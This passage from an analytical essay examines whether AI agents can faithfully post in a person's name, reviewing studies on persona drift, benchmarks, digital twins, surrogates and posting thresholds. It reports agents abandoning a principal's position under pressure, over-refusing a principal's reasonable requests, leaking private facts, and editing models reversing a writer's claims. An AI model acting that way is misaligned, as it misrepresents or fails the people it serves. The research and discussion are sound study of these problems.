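Sadki's warning that richer descriptions can push a copy towards the model's defaults appears to come from the same group at Columbia. Columbia DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a project page, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive answers. Taken literally, this would mean that Okafor makes the problem worse by giving the agent more of her speeches.

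The underlying experiment supports a narrower claim. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from census-based profiles containing facts such as age, sex, race and state. They then asked language models to add detail in stages, first income and occupation, then tastes and political affiliation, and finally a free-form description. They generated about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate elections and opinion surveys.

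The bare census profiles came closest to real election results. As the share of model-written detail grew, the simulated voters moved left, until one simulation of the 2024 presidential election had every state voting Democratic. They also became more likely to choose greener cars and to pick *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The invented life stories were unusually cheerful, with many words like "proud" and "community" and little hardship, which Li and colleagues think helps explain the shift. The only exception they found was the model Yi-34B, which leaned clearly to the right.

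None of the added detail was true information about a real person. In the mega-study, the detail was true information about real people, and adding more of it raised the correlation without reducing accuracy. Okafor can therefore safely add her speeches, but she should be more careful with notes that the agent writes about her. An agent that fills in USER.md or MEMORY.md may record a guess, such as "cares deeply about tenants' rights", and read it back a week later as a fact. Summarising alone seems to be less of a problem, since a version of the survey about a tenth as long worked almost as well as the original.

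### Pressure in a conversation

An agent can also abandon the position of the person it represents partway through a thread. Suppose Okafor's agent correctly posts that a rent cap would shrink the supply of flats, and a tenants' group replies angrily five times. By the sixth reply, the agent may concede that a temporary cap would be reasonable. It ends up with the tenants' group's opinion because of the model's own readiness to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy and usually trace it to training on human ratings.

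*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a benchmark for situations like this. In each of its 75 items, an agent receives a private briefing from a principal, then talks with another party who probes, flatters or invents deadlines. In one example, a car seller's briefing sets a minimum price of $12,000. When a buyer threatens to walk away, the agent accepts $11,500 and adds that the seller is pretty motivated. Other items check that the agent still helps its own principal, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

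Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the items, with three versions of the instructions and five repetitions. AI judges decided whether each conversation had harmed the principal.

| Models | Conversations judged harmful |
|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Sonnet and several Gemini models | 5.5% to 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B | 53.6% to 75.3% |

The three worst models failed mostly by refusing their own principal's reasonable requests. They did this in 67% of their conversations and leaked private facts in only 3%. For the nine best models, the rates were 14% and 12%. Li and Shi don't report separately how often agents gave up a stated position, so their results show that agents can serve a principal badly when dealing with others, but not how often Okafor's agent would give up her position. The other party was also a language model, and a determined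 human might be more persuasive.

They tried to fix the problem with seven standing rules, including one to keep a public position no matter how often the other side repeats itself. The rules cut one model's failures from 25% to 12%, but made no consistent difference across the nine better models and made the other three refuse even more. Further training reduced some failures but increased others. The trade-off may be tolerable for posting, since an agent that refuses too readily mostly posts less.

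### Editing that changes the argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that Okafor would be safe from all this if she wrote the posts herself and asked the agent only to tidy them.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Compared with people who had no access, those who relied heavily on the model were 68.9% more likely to write an essay that took no side. They also felt that the essay was less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with it. The researchers conclude that such essays fail to convey the writers' actual opinions. This may be right, but the participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

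A second experiment avoids that problem by using existing essays. The researchers had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The models made larger changes than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes varied in direction. Based on the researchers' reading of the essays, the models' shift appears to be toward support for self-driving cars.

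Models could change a claim even when asked to fix only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and added that self-driving cars would bring real advantages once the country could introduce them efficiently. The paper gives examples of such reversals but no count, so they may be rare. The models tested were also small and fast, and stronger models probably follow the instruction more closely. But a single reversed clause would be enough to misstate Okafor's position on the rent cap.

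Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training is a cause, because it rewards text that most people like and has no mechanism for preserving what a particular writer meant. This matches the account of defaults above.

### Whether better models or personal training would fix it

To see whether newer models would correct these faults, Peng and colleagues repeated the mega-study with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. None did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Removing most of the randomness from GPT-4.1's answers raised the correlation slightly, to 0.232.

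Nobody seems to have rerun the whole mega-study on the strongest models of late 2026, but smaller tests from this year suggest the same conclusion. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used the same survey to predict whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products at a given price. The small model GPT-5.4-nano, given a person's full survey, was right 57% of the time in one round and 56% in another. The full-sized GPT-5.4 was not significantly better in both rounds. The people gave the same answer twice 85% of the time, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

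*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models and richer data improved some results, but the twins still gave little information about which people differ from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used personality questionnaires and likewise found that models often stayed near their own priors or the population average, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

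Extra training on human answers has not clearly solved the problem either. Peng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 survey, but it did not significantly outperform the original. They also tested Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments. It was more accurate than the Llama model it was built from but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Both models were trained on data from many people. Training a model on one person's own writing might work better, but none of these tests tried it.

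Evidence close to the question has helped. Deng and colleagues replaced the full survey with answers to seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, plus a rule for when each should count. With the same small model and no new facts about anyone, accuracy rose by 5 points in one round and 7 in the other. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) similarly reports that twins given a person's earlier ratings of messages to help people stop smoking predicted new ratings better than models without them.

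This suggests that Okafor's verdicts on a dozen specific proposals would help more than another hundred pages of speeches. The proposals could include a cap that exempts new buildings, a cap that expires after two years, or a subsidy paid to tenants. She would first have to decide what she thinks of each one.

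## The third view: only the person can say what the person thinks

Okafor has never considered a rent cap that exempts new buildings, so even a complete record would not contain her opinion of one. On the third view, this problem would remain even if the model had no opinions of its own.

Defenders of this view can point out that people form many views only when someone asks, and later change some of them. They can also argue that stating a position commits the speaker to it, which even an accurate prediction can't do. Better technology might weaken the first argument, but it wouldn't affect the second.

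### Views that form when someone asks

An exemption for new buildings would protect part of the supply of flats, so Okafor's reason for opposing rent caps might no longer apply. She would have to think about whether builders would trust the exemption to last, and whether landlords of older flats would sell up. She could decide either way, and might give a council officer one answer on Monday and a journalist a different one on Friday.

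The philosopher Peter Singer formed a view in this way in an email exchange that Ghose, Häyry and Singer (2025) published in *Sentience and Beyond*. Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University, had remarked that nobody may expose other people to disgusting smells. Singer first replied that farting in public isn't a crime. He then wondered whether Häyry meant that a research ethics committee would block such an experiment, granted that it might, and suggested that the committee could be wrong. He ended up allowing the experiment if the subjects could easily move away, the research had a reasonable prospect of producing significant knowledge, and nobody faced further risks. Searching his books would probably not have turned up that list of conditions.

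Someone who knew that Singer is a utilitarian, and so judges actions by their consequences, might still have guessed most of it. Many new questions have predictable answers. If the council proposed to abolish the waiting list, anyone who had read a few of Okafor's posts could guess her reaction. The argument is strongest where a person's commitments conflict, as Okafor's do on the exemption.

### DigiDan and the later Dennett

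Some of the best evidence about changed minds comes from an experiment that tested how well a language model could imitate a living philosopher. In the early 2020s, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby, David Schwitzgebel and Eric Schwitzgebel trained GPT-3 further on most of Daniel Dennett's philosophical work, 15 books and 269 articles, with his cooperation. They called the result DigiDan.

*DigiDan's "Mistake"* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dennett answered ten philosophical questions and the model answered each one four times. For each question, 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from the five short answers. They were right 51% of the time, against 20% by chance. *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022) had predicted that professional philosophers would succeed over 80% of the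 time. The 302 philosophy blog readers who took part did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance at telling the model from a human philosopher.

On two of the ten questions, at least one of the model's answers got more votes than Dennett's. One was whether anyone could ever build a robot with beliefs. The model's most popular answer was that some robots already have them, and it cited the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous and can't act on them. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Eleven experts chose the model's most popular answer, five chose Dennett's, and the other nine chose one of the model's remaining three.

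The experts had good reasons for their choice. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for arguing that anything has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A chess machine qualifies, since the easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to save the piece. By the end of his career, Dennett was much more sceptical about AI and was warning about "counterfeit people". But these later writings were a small part of his work, and the model reproduced the view that dominated the rest. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time.

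Under the definition applied to Okafor, the model misstated Dennett's position, even though its answer fitted most of his work and persuaded more experts than his own answer did. Strasser and colleagues had warned that a model might seem to represent Dennett's views, even to experts, when it did not.

Strasser and colleagues also asked a version of the model what Dennett would say about whether AI could have phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Two of its four answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. They suggest that a faithful answer could have accepted conscious AI in principle while objecting to the phrase "phenomenal consciousness", but none of the four did so. An agent that varied this much when posting for someone would eventually post contradictory views in that person's name.

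One reader of Schwitzgebel's blog proposed giving more weight to recent writing. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but cautioned that relying heavily on too little text could give strange or unstable results. An agent that searches dated documents could also be told to prefer the latest one, so detecting a recorded change of mind is mostly a matter of finding the right document. But if Okafor changed her mind last week and told nobody, no way of weighting her past writing would reveal it.

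Aaron Zimmerman, another respondent, suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. GPT-3 couldn't do much of that. Current models reason at length before answering, so a model might follow Dennett's arguments to the conclusion he reached. It might also reach a different one, and someone would have to ask the person to find out whether it had.

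Schwitzgebel thinks DigiDan captured Dennett's content better than his style, and that it lacked his wit and sparkle. Okafor's agent did the opposite, matching her voice but misstating her view. The difference may come from the training text. Dennett left millions of words of explicit argument, whereas Okafor's agent had twenty short posts and a description of her jokes. DigiDan was also built on GPT-3, which wrote more clumsily than today's models.

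### Fidelity against novelty

Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, argues that every replica has to trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful one could only quote existing text, and Dennett discussed using DigiDan that way. Most users want a replica to combine ideas and answer new questions. But the further it moves from the text, the more likely its answers are to be random or generic.

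Sharma compares this to an app that recommends restaurants. When novelty is set low, the app suggests more Mexican and Indian places to someone who likes those foods. When it is set higher, the app suggests a Thai place that people with similar tastes rate well. Beyond that, its picks become arbitrary.

A bad recommendation spoils one evening for the diner, and nobody takes it as the diner's own opinion of the food. Okafor's followers would take a speculative post as her own opinion, so she has more reason than the diner to keep novelty low.

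Making a language model less random won't make it represent Okafor's views faithfully. A setting called temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. When Strasser and colleagues lowered it from the usual 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.25 on an early version of DigiDan, the answers seemed to become more bland and evasive, with some beginning "There is no easy answer to this question". To ensure that the agent was faithful to her views, Okafor would have to restrict it to dated quotations. It could then report what she said about rent caps two years ago, but it couldn't post anything about the exemption.

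### What a digital twin would have to be

The term "digital twin" hides this problem, according to *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026). Engineers use the term for a computer model that is continuously updated with data from the physical system it represents. A dashboard that updates from a car's sensors qualifies, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however precise.

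Annoni and colleagues consider three increasingly demanding meanings the term could have for a model of a person. They argue that current systems satisfy none of them.

| Reading | What the twin would need | Why current models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist | Answers that people who know the person can't reliably tell from real ones | Missing data, invented answers, and a fixed model of someone who changes |
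| Representational | Also the knowledge and experience behind the person's answers, and consistent conduct across work, friendships and other settings | Records capture a tiny part of a life, and models struggle to stay consistent across settings |
| Phenomenal | Also experiences like the person's own | Models are almost certainly not conscious |

The representational reading requires the right answer for the right reason. In Annoni and colleagues' example, a model might predict that the philosopher Derek Parfit enjoyed photography because many similar people do, when his own reason might have been his trips to Venice. An agent could likewise predict correctly that Okafor opposes rent caps but have no information about her worry over supply. If the question then changed to an exemption, the agent would have no basis for predicting why it might matter to her.

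The case against the behaviourist reading is less secure. Annoni and colleagues cite the Dennett experiment as evidence that experts can tell a model from the person. The experts could on average, but they were wrong almost half the time, and a current model might well fool them more often. The test also seems to have a deeper flaw. The model's answer to the robot question did well because it matched Dennett's reputation, so a model could pass by repeating a famous view that the person has since abandoned.

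The phenomenal reading requires the agent to share Okafor's experiences, which is more than she needs, since a good press officer doesn't share them either. The engineering definition describes her problem better. A turbine has sensors that report its state, but the agent receives Okafor's opinions only when she expresses them.

### What lets one party speak for another

A friend who knows Okafor well might guess that she will support the exemption. If Okafor then opposed it, her followers could say that the friend was wrong, but they could accuse Okafor of going back on her word only if she had announced her support herself.

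In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains how one person's words can commit another. He starts from cases such as a power of attorney, where one person signs the papers and another thereby sells a house. A spokesperson's statement likewise commits the principal as if he had made it himself, even if he is asleep at the time. For this to work, the principal must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know that this particular spokesperson has the authority.

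The spokesperson doesn't have to believe the statement. Ludwig's example is a spokesman who denied, on President Nixon's behalf, that anyone had put a certain decision before Nixon. The spokesman may well have thought this was false, but if the denial was a lie, Nixon was the one who lied.

So an agent that always guessed Okafor's views correctly would still need authority before its posts could commit him. But Ludwig's account shows that "only the person can say" is too strong, because people often have others speak for them. Ludwig even allows spokespeople to choose their own words, as long as the principal has explained his views to them. The principal is then answerable for the gist, but he can disavow details he never had in mind and anything that clearly contradicts what he told the spokesperson to convey.

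Okafor asked for posts in her style and told the agent nothing about rent caps, so she has good grounds for disavowing the one it published. She shouldn't wait long to do so, because Ludwig suggests that silence may count as endorsement once a principal knows about a statement and has had a chance to reject it.

The exemption is a harder case because Okafor has no view on it for the agent to pass on. Ludwig notes that a principal can also authorize someone to make commitments for them, as with a general power of attorney. If Okafor gave her agent that power, its post would settle her public position instead of reporting it. She probably did not mean to grant that power when she asked for some short, dry posts.

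It is also doubtful that an agent can be a spokesperson. Ludwig holds that a spokesperson intentionally uses words with a certain meaning, and Annoni and colleagues hold that a model's output carries no communicative intentions. If they are right, the post isn't a spokesperson's statement. It isn't like a letter or a recording either, because Okafor never composed the message.

A more practical problem is that her followers think she writes the posts herself. They don't know about the arrangement, so Ludwig's condition on the audience isn't met, and the posts look to them like direct assertions that Okafor never made. Labelling the account would fix this misunderstanding, but not the errors. Dennett's arrangement was much stricter, since Strasser and colleagues shared specific outputs only with his explicit permission, though that permission didn't mean he agreed with the outputs.

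An agent might know what every member of an organisation thinks and still not know the organisation's position. In Ludwig's example, a chess club will meet at the library on Friday nights if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A third of the members doubt the location, another third the time, and the rest the facilities. The club votes on each condition separately, and each passes with a two-thirds majority. The club then officially holds that all three conditions are met, although no member believes this. An agent that had polled the members on whether the library met every condition would have predicted the opposite. If Okafor's charity decides its policy by votes like these, its position on rent caps depends on what the board has decided.

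### Peter Singer and his chatbot

Petersinger.ai is a hard test for the third view because Singer could read the chatbot's answers and judge them. Its creator, Sankalpa Ghose, collected Singer's writings and interview transcripts for the chatbot to search, wrote detailed instructions for its character, and revised those instructions using Singer's comments. As with DigiDan, the content was better than the style. Ghose recalls in *Is that what I think like?* that Singer said an early version's answers were accurate but not direct enough. Singer also objected to the word "delves", which he never uses.

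In a December 2024 interview, Häyry asked the chatbot whether scientists should stop experimenting on *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, if it might be able to suffer. The chatbot recommended caution and appealed to the precautionary principle. Ghose and colleagues report that Singer concluded the chatbot had got nothing "really wrong". Enfoque Educación's *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher* put the same questions to Singer and his AI version and found their answers closely aligned, though Singer thought the AI version might be "a bit more cautious".

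Singer would have said more clearly than the chatbot did that an animal with only a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain. He was puzzled by the appeal to the precautionary principle, which he thinks utilitarians shouldn't treat as a principle in its own right. He would also have argued with Häyry's negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, whereas the chatbot called Häyry's perspective thoughtful and asked a friendly question. Singer wrote that negative utilitarianism, taken strictly, would forbid causing one person a pinprick to make billions much happier.

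These differences don't show that Singer's views are unpredictable. Ghose chose the mild tone, and could presumably make the chatbot more combative. The chatbot's success is hard to explain on a strict version of the third view. But Singer is a favourable subject because he has published arguments for decades and actively helped correct the chatbot, whereas Okafor has given her agent twenty posts and no feedback.

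In Fair Observer's *Outside the Box* (2024), a columnist asked a chatbot of the political scientist John Mearsheimer about Israel's attack on Lebanon that month. The chatbot based its answer partly on the 2006 conflict. The columnist thought the answer was exactly what Mearsheimer would say, but the article doesn't mention checking with him. When the columnist asked whether Mearsheimer monitored the chatbot, it replied in the first person, as Mearsheimer, that he did not and that he might disagree with some of its answers. The claim that he didn't monitor it is unlikely to have come from his books on international politics.

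Singer's corrections led Häyry, in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, to ask why Singer's current reading of his old writings should have special authority, since he is also interpreting them. Singer's published work may point towards more caution than he now accepts. A chatbot that could draw on all of that work might represent it more accurately than he does.

In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) replied that he can always say his past writings were mistaken and explain why. Readers are free to reject his reasons and prefer the chatbot's answer. He thinks the comparison makes any shift in his views more transparent.

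Häyry's question is about what Singer's writings imply, and a careful reader or a good model might answer that better than Singer. But a post in someone's name is a claim about what that person thinks now. If Okafor's agent notices that her testimony supports the exemption, it should tell her, because she may find the argument persuasive. It shouldn't publish the conclusion as her view before she accepts it.

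### When there is no position to misstate

The original definition of a misstatement assumes that Okafor would give a definite answer if asked. But her answer on the exemption might depend on who asked and how long she had to think. If so, she has no position for a post to contradict, and the definition would not count a post for or against the exemption as a misstatement. That seems wrong, because the post would lead her followers to believe she had made up her mind.

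If we repair the definition by counting a post as a misstatement only when she would reject it after reading it, we miss cases where the post changes her mind. She might read a persuasive post in her own voice, see forty approving replies and decide that she agrees. Ludwig points out that a principal who endorses a statement afterwards didn't necessarily intend it all along.

It seems better to say that a post also misstates what she thinks if it attributes a settled view to her when she has none. Posts for and against the exemption would then both be misstatements. A post saying she was undecided would be accurate, though the agent would need some evidence of that too.

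For a question that Okafor hasn't decided, this reduces the rough formula for misstatements to 1 − A, where A is the chance that the agent abstains. R is 0 because there is no record of her view to find, and G is 0 because the agent can't be right if it takes a side. If A is 0.1, as before, the agent will misstate her position on nine out of ten undecided questions. Neither a better search tool nor a model that is better at guessing her settled views will change that number.

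The definition of an unsupported attribution does not need to change. Okafor's record contains no view on the exemption, so a post that attributes one to her is unsupported, whatever she would say if asked. The agent could still post what she told the committee about supply, with the date and a link to the transcript, and ask her privately about the exemption.

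## The fourth view: an imperfect stand-in can still be worth having

Okafor set up the agent because she had no time to post. If it asks her about every new question, she has to find time to answer, and in a busy week she won't. On the fourth view, Okafor might still do well to keep her agent running, even if the first three views are all correct about why agents misstate people. That depends on what her followers would get instead. Without the agent, her charity might say nothing in the week the council votes on housing. A press officer could post for her, but press officers also misstate their employers' views.

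### How well human deputies do

When a patient can't decide about treatment, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers describe an imaginary case, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask the patient which treatments they would want. They then ask the surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have appointed.

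*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median of 71%. Evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, but one 1994 study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to markedly higher accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such talks mainly seem to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Some language models similarly became less likely to say they didn't know when researchers gave them documents that didn't contain the answer.

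Even these percentages can overstate how well a stand-in knows a person's views. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering yes would have been more accurate. Across all four scenarios, agreement was 76.5%, but kappa never rose above 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

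Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule of this kind. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. A crude rule did as well as the surrogates, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an agent. But the rule used no information about individual patients, so it would have been wrong about every patient with an unusual wish. A similar rule based on Okafor's job would probably miss her opposition to rent caps, which is unusual for someone in that job.

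Political staff have a different task, closer to speaking for an organisation. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked 101 senior aides from 91 US congressional offices to estimate how many of their constituents supported five policies (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). Support for background checks on gun sales was at least 73% in every district, but 91% of the aides underestimated it in their own. On limits to carbon dioxide emissions, 78% underestimated support. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

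Aides did worse when their own opinions differed from their constituents', and when they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and citizens' groups. An agent has similar weaknesses if it falls back on the model default or picks up opinions from the feed. However, fewer than one in ten invited aides replied, and a whole district's opinions are harder to judge than one employer's. The aides would probably have predicted their own member of Congress's views much better, because they could ask. Similarly, the surrogates' 68% is a baseline for deputies who can't ask, and Okafor's press officer can usually phone her.

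### The Stanford interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave language models much more information than twenty short posts. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The researchers then gave a model each person's full transcript and had it answer as that person on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants also took the survey themselves, then again two weeks later.

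The best-known result is that the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. This "normalised accuracy" makes the same correction for people's inconsistency that Toubia and colleagues made.

Suppose Okafor answers 100 survey questions. Two weeks later she gives the same answer to 81 of them, and her agent matches 69 of her original answers. These figures are almost the same as the study's averages (81.25% and 68.85%). The agent's normalised accuracy is 69/81, or 0.85, but it gave 31 wrong answers, not the 15 that a reader might expect from "85%".

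A score of 1 wouldn't mean the agent was perfect either. If Okafor says yes to a question nine times in ten, at random, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that always says yes will agree with her 90% of the time and score 1.10.

The 69% was harder to achieve than the surrogates' 68%, because the survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average. A random guess would be right 27% of the time, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no question about treatment. Much of the score still came from general knowledge, since agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71.

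Peng and colleagues later objected that the data weren't public and that nobody outside the project knew how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. An agent might have been repeating answers it had already seen. In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that more or less repeated interview questions. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, raw accuracy was 72.4% on the full set and 69.4% without the duplicates, so overlap had inflated the score only slightly. The transcripts remain private, and three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

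The revision gives some support to the fourth view. When the model had both the interview and the person's other survey answers, its accuracy rose to 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for the people themselves. Its answers also agreed with the person more often than with the model default (73% against 64%), the reverse of the result in the Columbia mega-study. This may be partly because the mega-study used entirely new questions, whereas these came from a survey the model had mostly seen.

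A shorter interview might work nearly as well. Removing 80% of each transcript, the equivalent of 96 minutes, lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. Okafor could probably spare 24 minutes for an interview.

The interview helped less with opinions, which Okafor's posts depend on, than with facts about people's lives. Agents with only demographic details were 65% accurate on facts and behaviour, and the interview raised that to 80%. On political attitudes and votes, it raised accuracy only from 62% to 67%, and adding the other survey answers brought it to 71%. Participants matched their own answers on these topics 78% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the original study tested questionnaires and set tasks. It didn't test live conversation or follow people as they changed over time, and a posting agent has to handle both.

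### Executives who use stand-ins

Jeremy Allaire, who runs the cryptocurrency company Circle, used Claude to build an agent from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the agent first helped him write drafts. He liked the results enough to open it to more than 1,000 employees, who can try out an idea on it before they bring it to him. Allaire could correct a draft before anyone else saw it, but he can't do that when the agent talks with employees live. They know they are talking to software, though, and can still ask him if they doubt an answer.

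Meta has been building something similar for its much larger staff. *Should you build an AI clone of your CEO?* (Armstrong, 2026) describes an avatar of Mark Zuckerberg, trained on his tone, views and past decisions, that would answer employees' questions and guide them. Armstrong objects that this creates thousands of new decisions without adding accountability. Having the avatar guide employees does make the arrangement riskier. If it wrongly tells a team that Zuckerberg would dislike its project, the team may drop the idea without his ever having the chance to correct the mistake.

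In April 2026, an AI clone of Sam Sidhu, the chief executive of Customers Bank, presented results on an earnings call to listeners outside the company. A column in Newspim, a South Korean news service, reports that the clone spoke for 30 minutes and that Sidhu revealed the substitution only afterwards. The column doesn't say who wrote or checked the words. Companies normally prepare such remarks in advance. If Customers Bank did, the clone was only the animator, in Goffman's terms, and had little opportunity to misstate Sidhu's views. Letting a clone improvise answers to analysts would be much riskier.

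None of the three companies seems to have published an error rate for its stand-in. The column describes one clear failure elsewhere. Caryn Marjorie, a Snapchat influencer, charged fans a dollar a minute to talk to her clone and earned about $70,000 in the first week. She got the blame when the clone went along with sexual conversations that she couldn't control, and she closed the service after eight months.

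A stand-in also isn't always better than waiting. The Straits Times quotes Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School and offered them his AI double for meetings. He said it went badly because "they actually want to meet me."

### Delegates and trustees

So far, a good stand-in has meant one that says what the principal would say. Political theorists call this kind of representative a delegate. A trustee instead uses their own judgement about what is best for the people they represent. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them.

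Medical surrogates disagree about whether to use software that predicts what a patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea, though a common theme was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use the software because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice.

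Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a language model takes each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four models to vote on each one's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes and a no would serve that person. In one version, it scored each option from 0 to 100 for six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores:

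U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a rent cap is worth 70 to a tenant in the first period and 40 in each later one, as flats become scarce, while having no cap is worth 50 throughout. With α at 0.3, the trustee votes for the cap, which totals about 87 against 71 for no cap, but with α at 1 the trustee votes against it, because the totals are 270 and 300.

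On contested policies, trustees that gave the long term most weight voted more like the model default than delegates did.

| Votes compared | Delegate agrees with model default | Trustee agrees with model default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, all profiles | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, all profiles | 63% | 83% |
| Republican profiles, all four models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles, all four models | 92% | 86% |

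Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The models' defaults matched the experts on all of those questions, so the same pull towards the default could explain both results. Since the voters were imaginary, Fulay and colleagues couldn't check whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. The models they used are also old now.

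A trustee departs from the principal's stated views by design. A member of parliament can defend doing this because they vote under their own name and their voters know about it. But if Okafor's agent concluded that supporting the cap would help her charity, and posted that she supports it, the post would misstate her view, however sound the reasoning. She might still want the agent to use a trustee's judgement about whether to post at all. It could reasonably hold back an angry remark that she would endorse today and regret next week.

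### When a guess is worth publishing

Suppose a correct statement brings a benefit b, a wrong one has a cost c, and silence is worth nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right, publishing gains pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive only when

p > c/(b + c)

If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct statement does good, the threshold is 0.9. This is the same rule as the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, except that Okafor starts from the harm. The last column below uses the 69% from the Stanford study, although a survey answer is only a rough substitute for a post.

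| Cost of a wrong statement | Publish if p exceeds | Average gain at p = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.50 | +0.38b |
| 2b | 0.67 | +0.07b |
| 9b | 0.90 | −2.10b |

An employee's question to the Allaire agent will often belong in the first row. A guess about how Allaire likes proposals presented might save an afternoon if it is right or waste one if it is wrong. Okafor's position on rent caps belongs nearer the last row, because journalists may quote the post, councillors may treat it as a commitment, and a correction will reach fewer people. So the same agent can be useful inside a company and harmful on a public account. But the audience is only a rough guide. A wrong answer to an employee about redundancies could be very harmful, while a public post thanking volunteers risks little.

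Silence can also do harm, which is the best argument for accepting more errors. If saying nothing loses s, the threshold falls to (c − s)/(b + c). With c at 9b and s equal to b, it drops from 0.9 to 0.8. In the week of the council vote, s might be larger than b. But the reduction applies only if the agent is Okafor's only alternative to silence. If she could find ten minutes to write the post herself, she wouldn't lose s by switching the agent off.

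The rule works best when applied to each question separately. An agent that is right 69% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on some topics. If it had a reliable estimate of p, it could post only on those. Park and colleagues found that the probabilities Claude Opus 5.5 gave for its survey answers were well calibrated, so answers it rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. Nobody seems to have shown the same for free-form posts. On a question that Okafor hasn't decided, p is 0 whichever side the agent takes.

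### What a press officer offers besides accuracy

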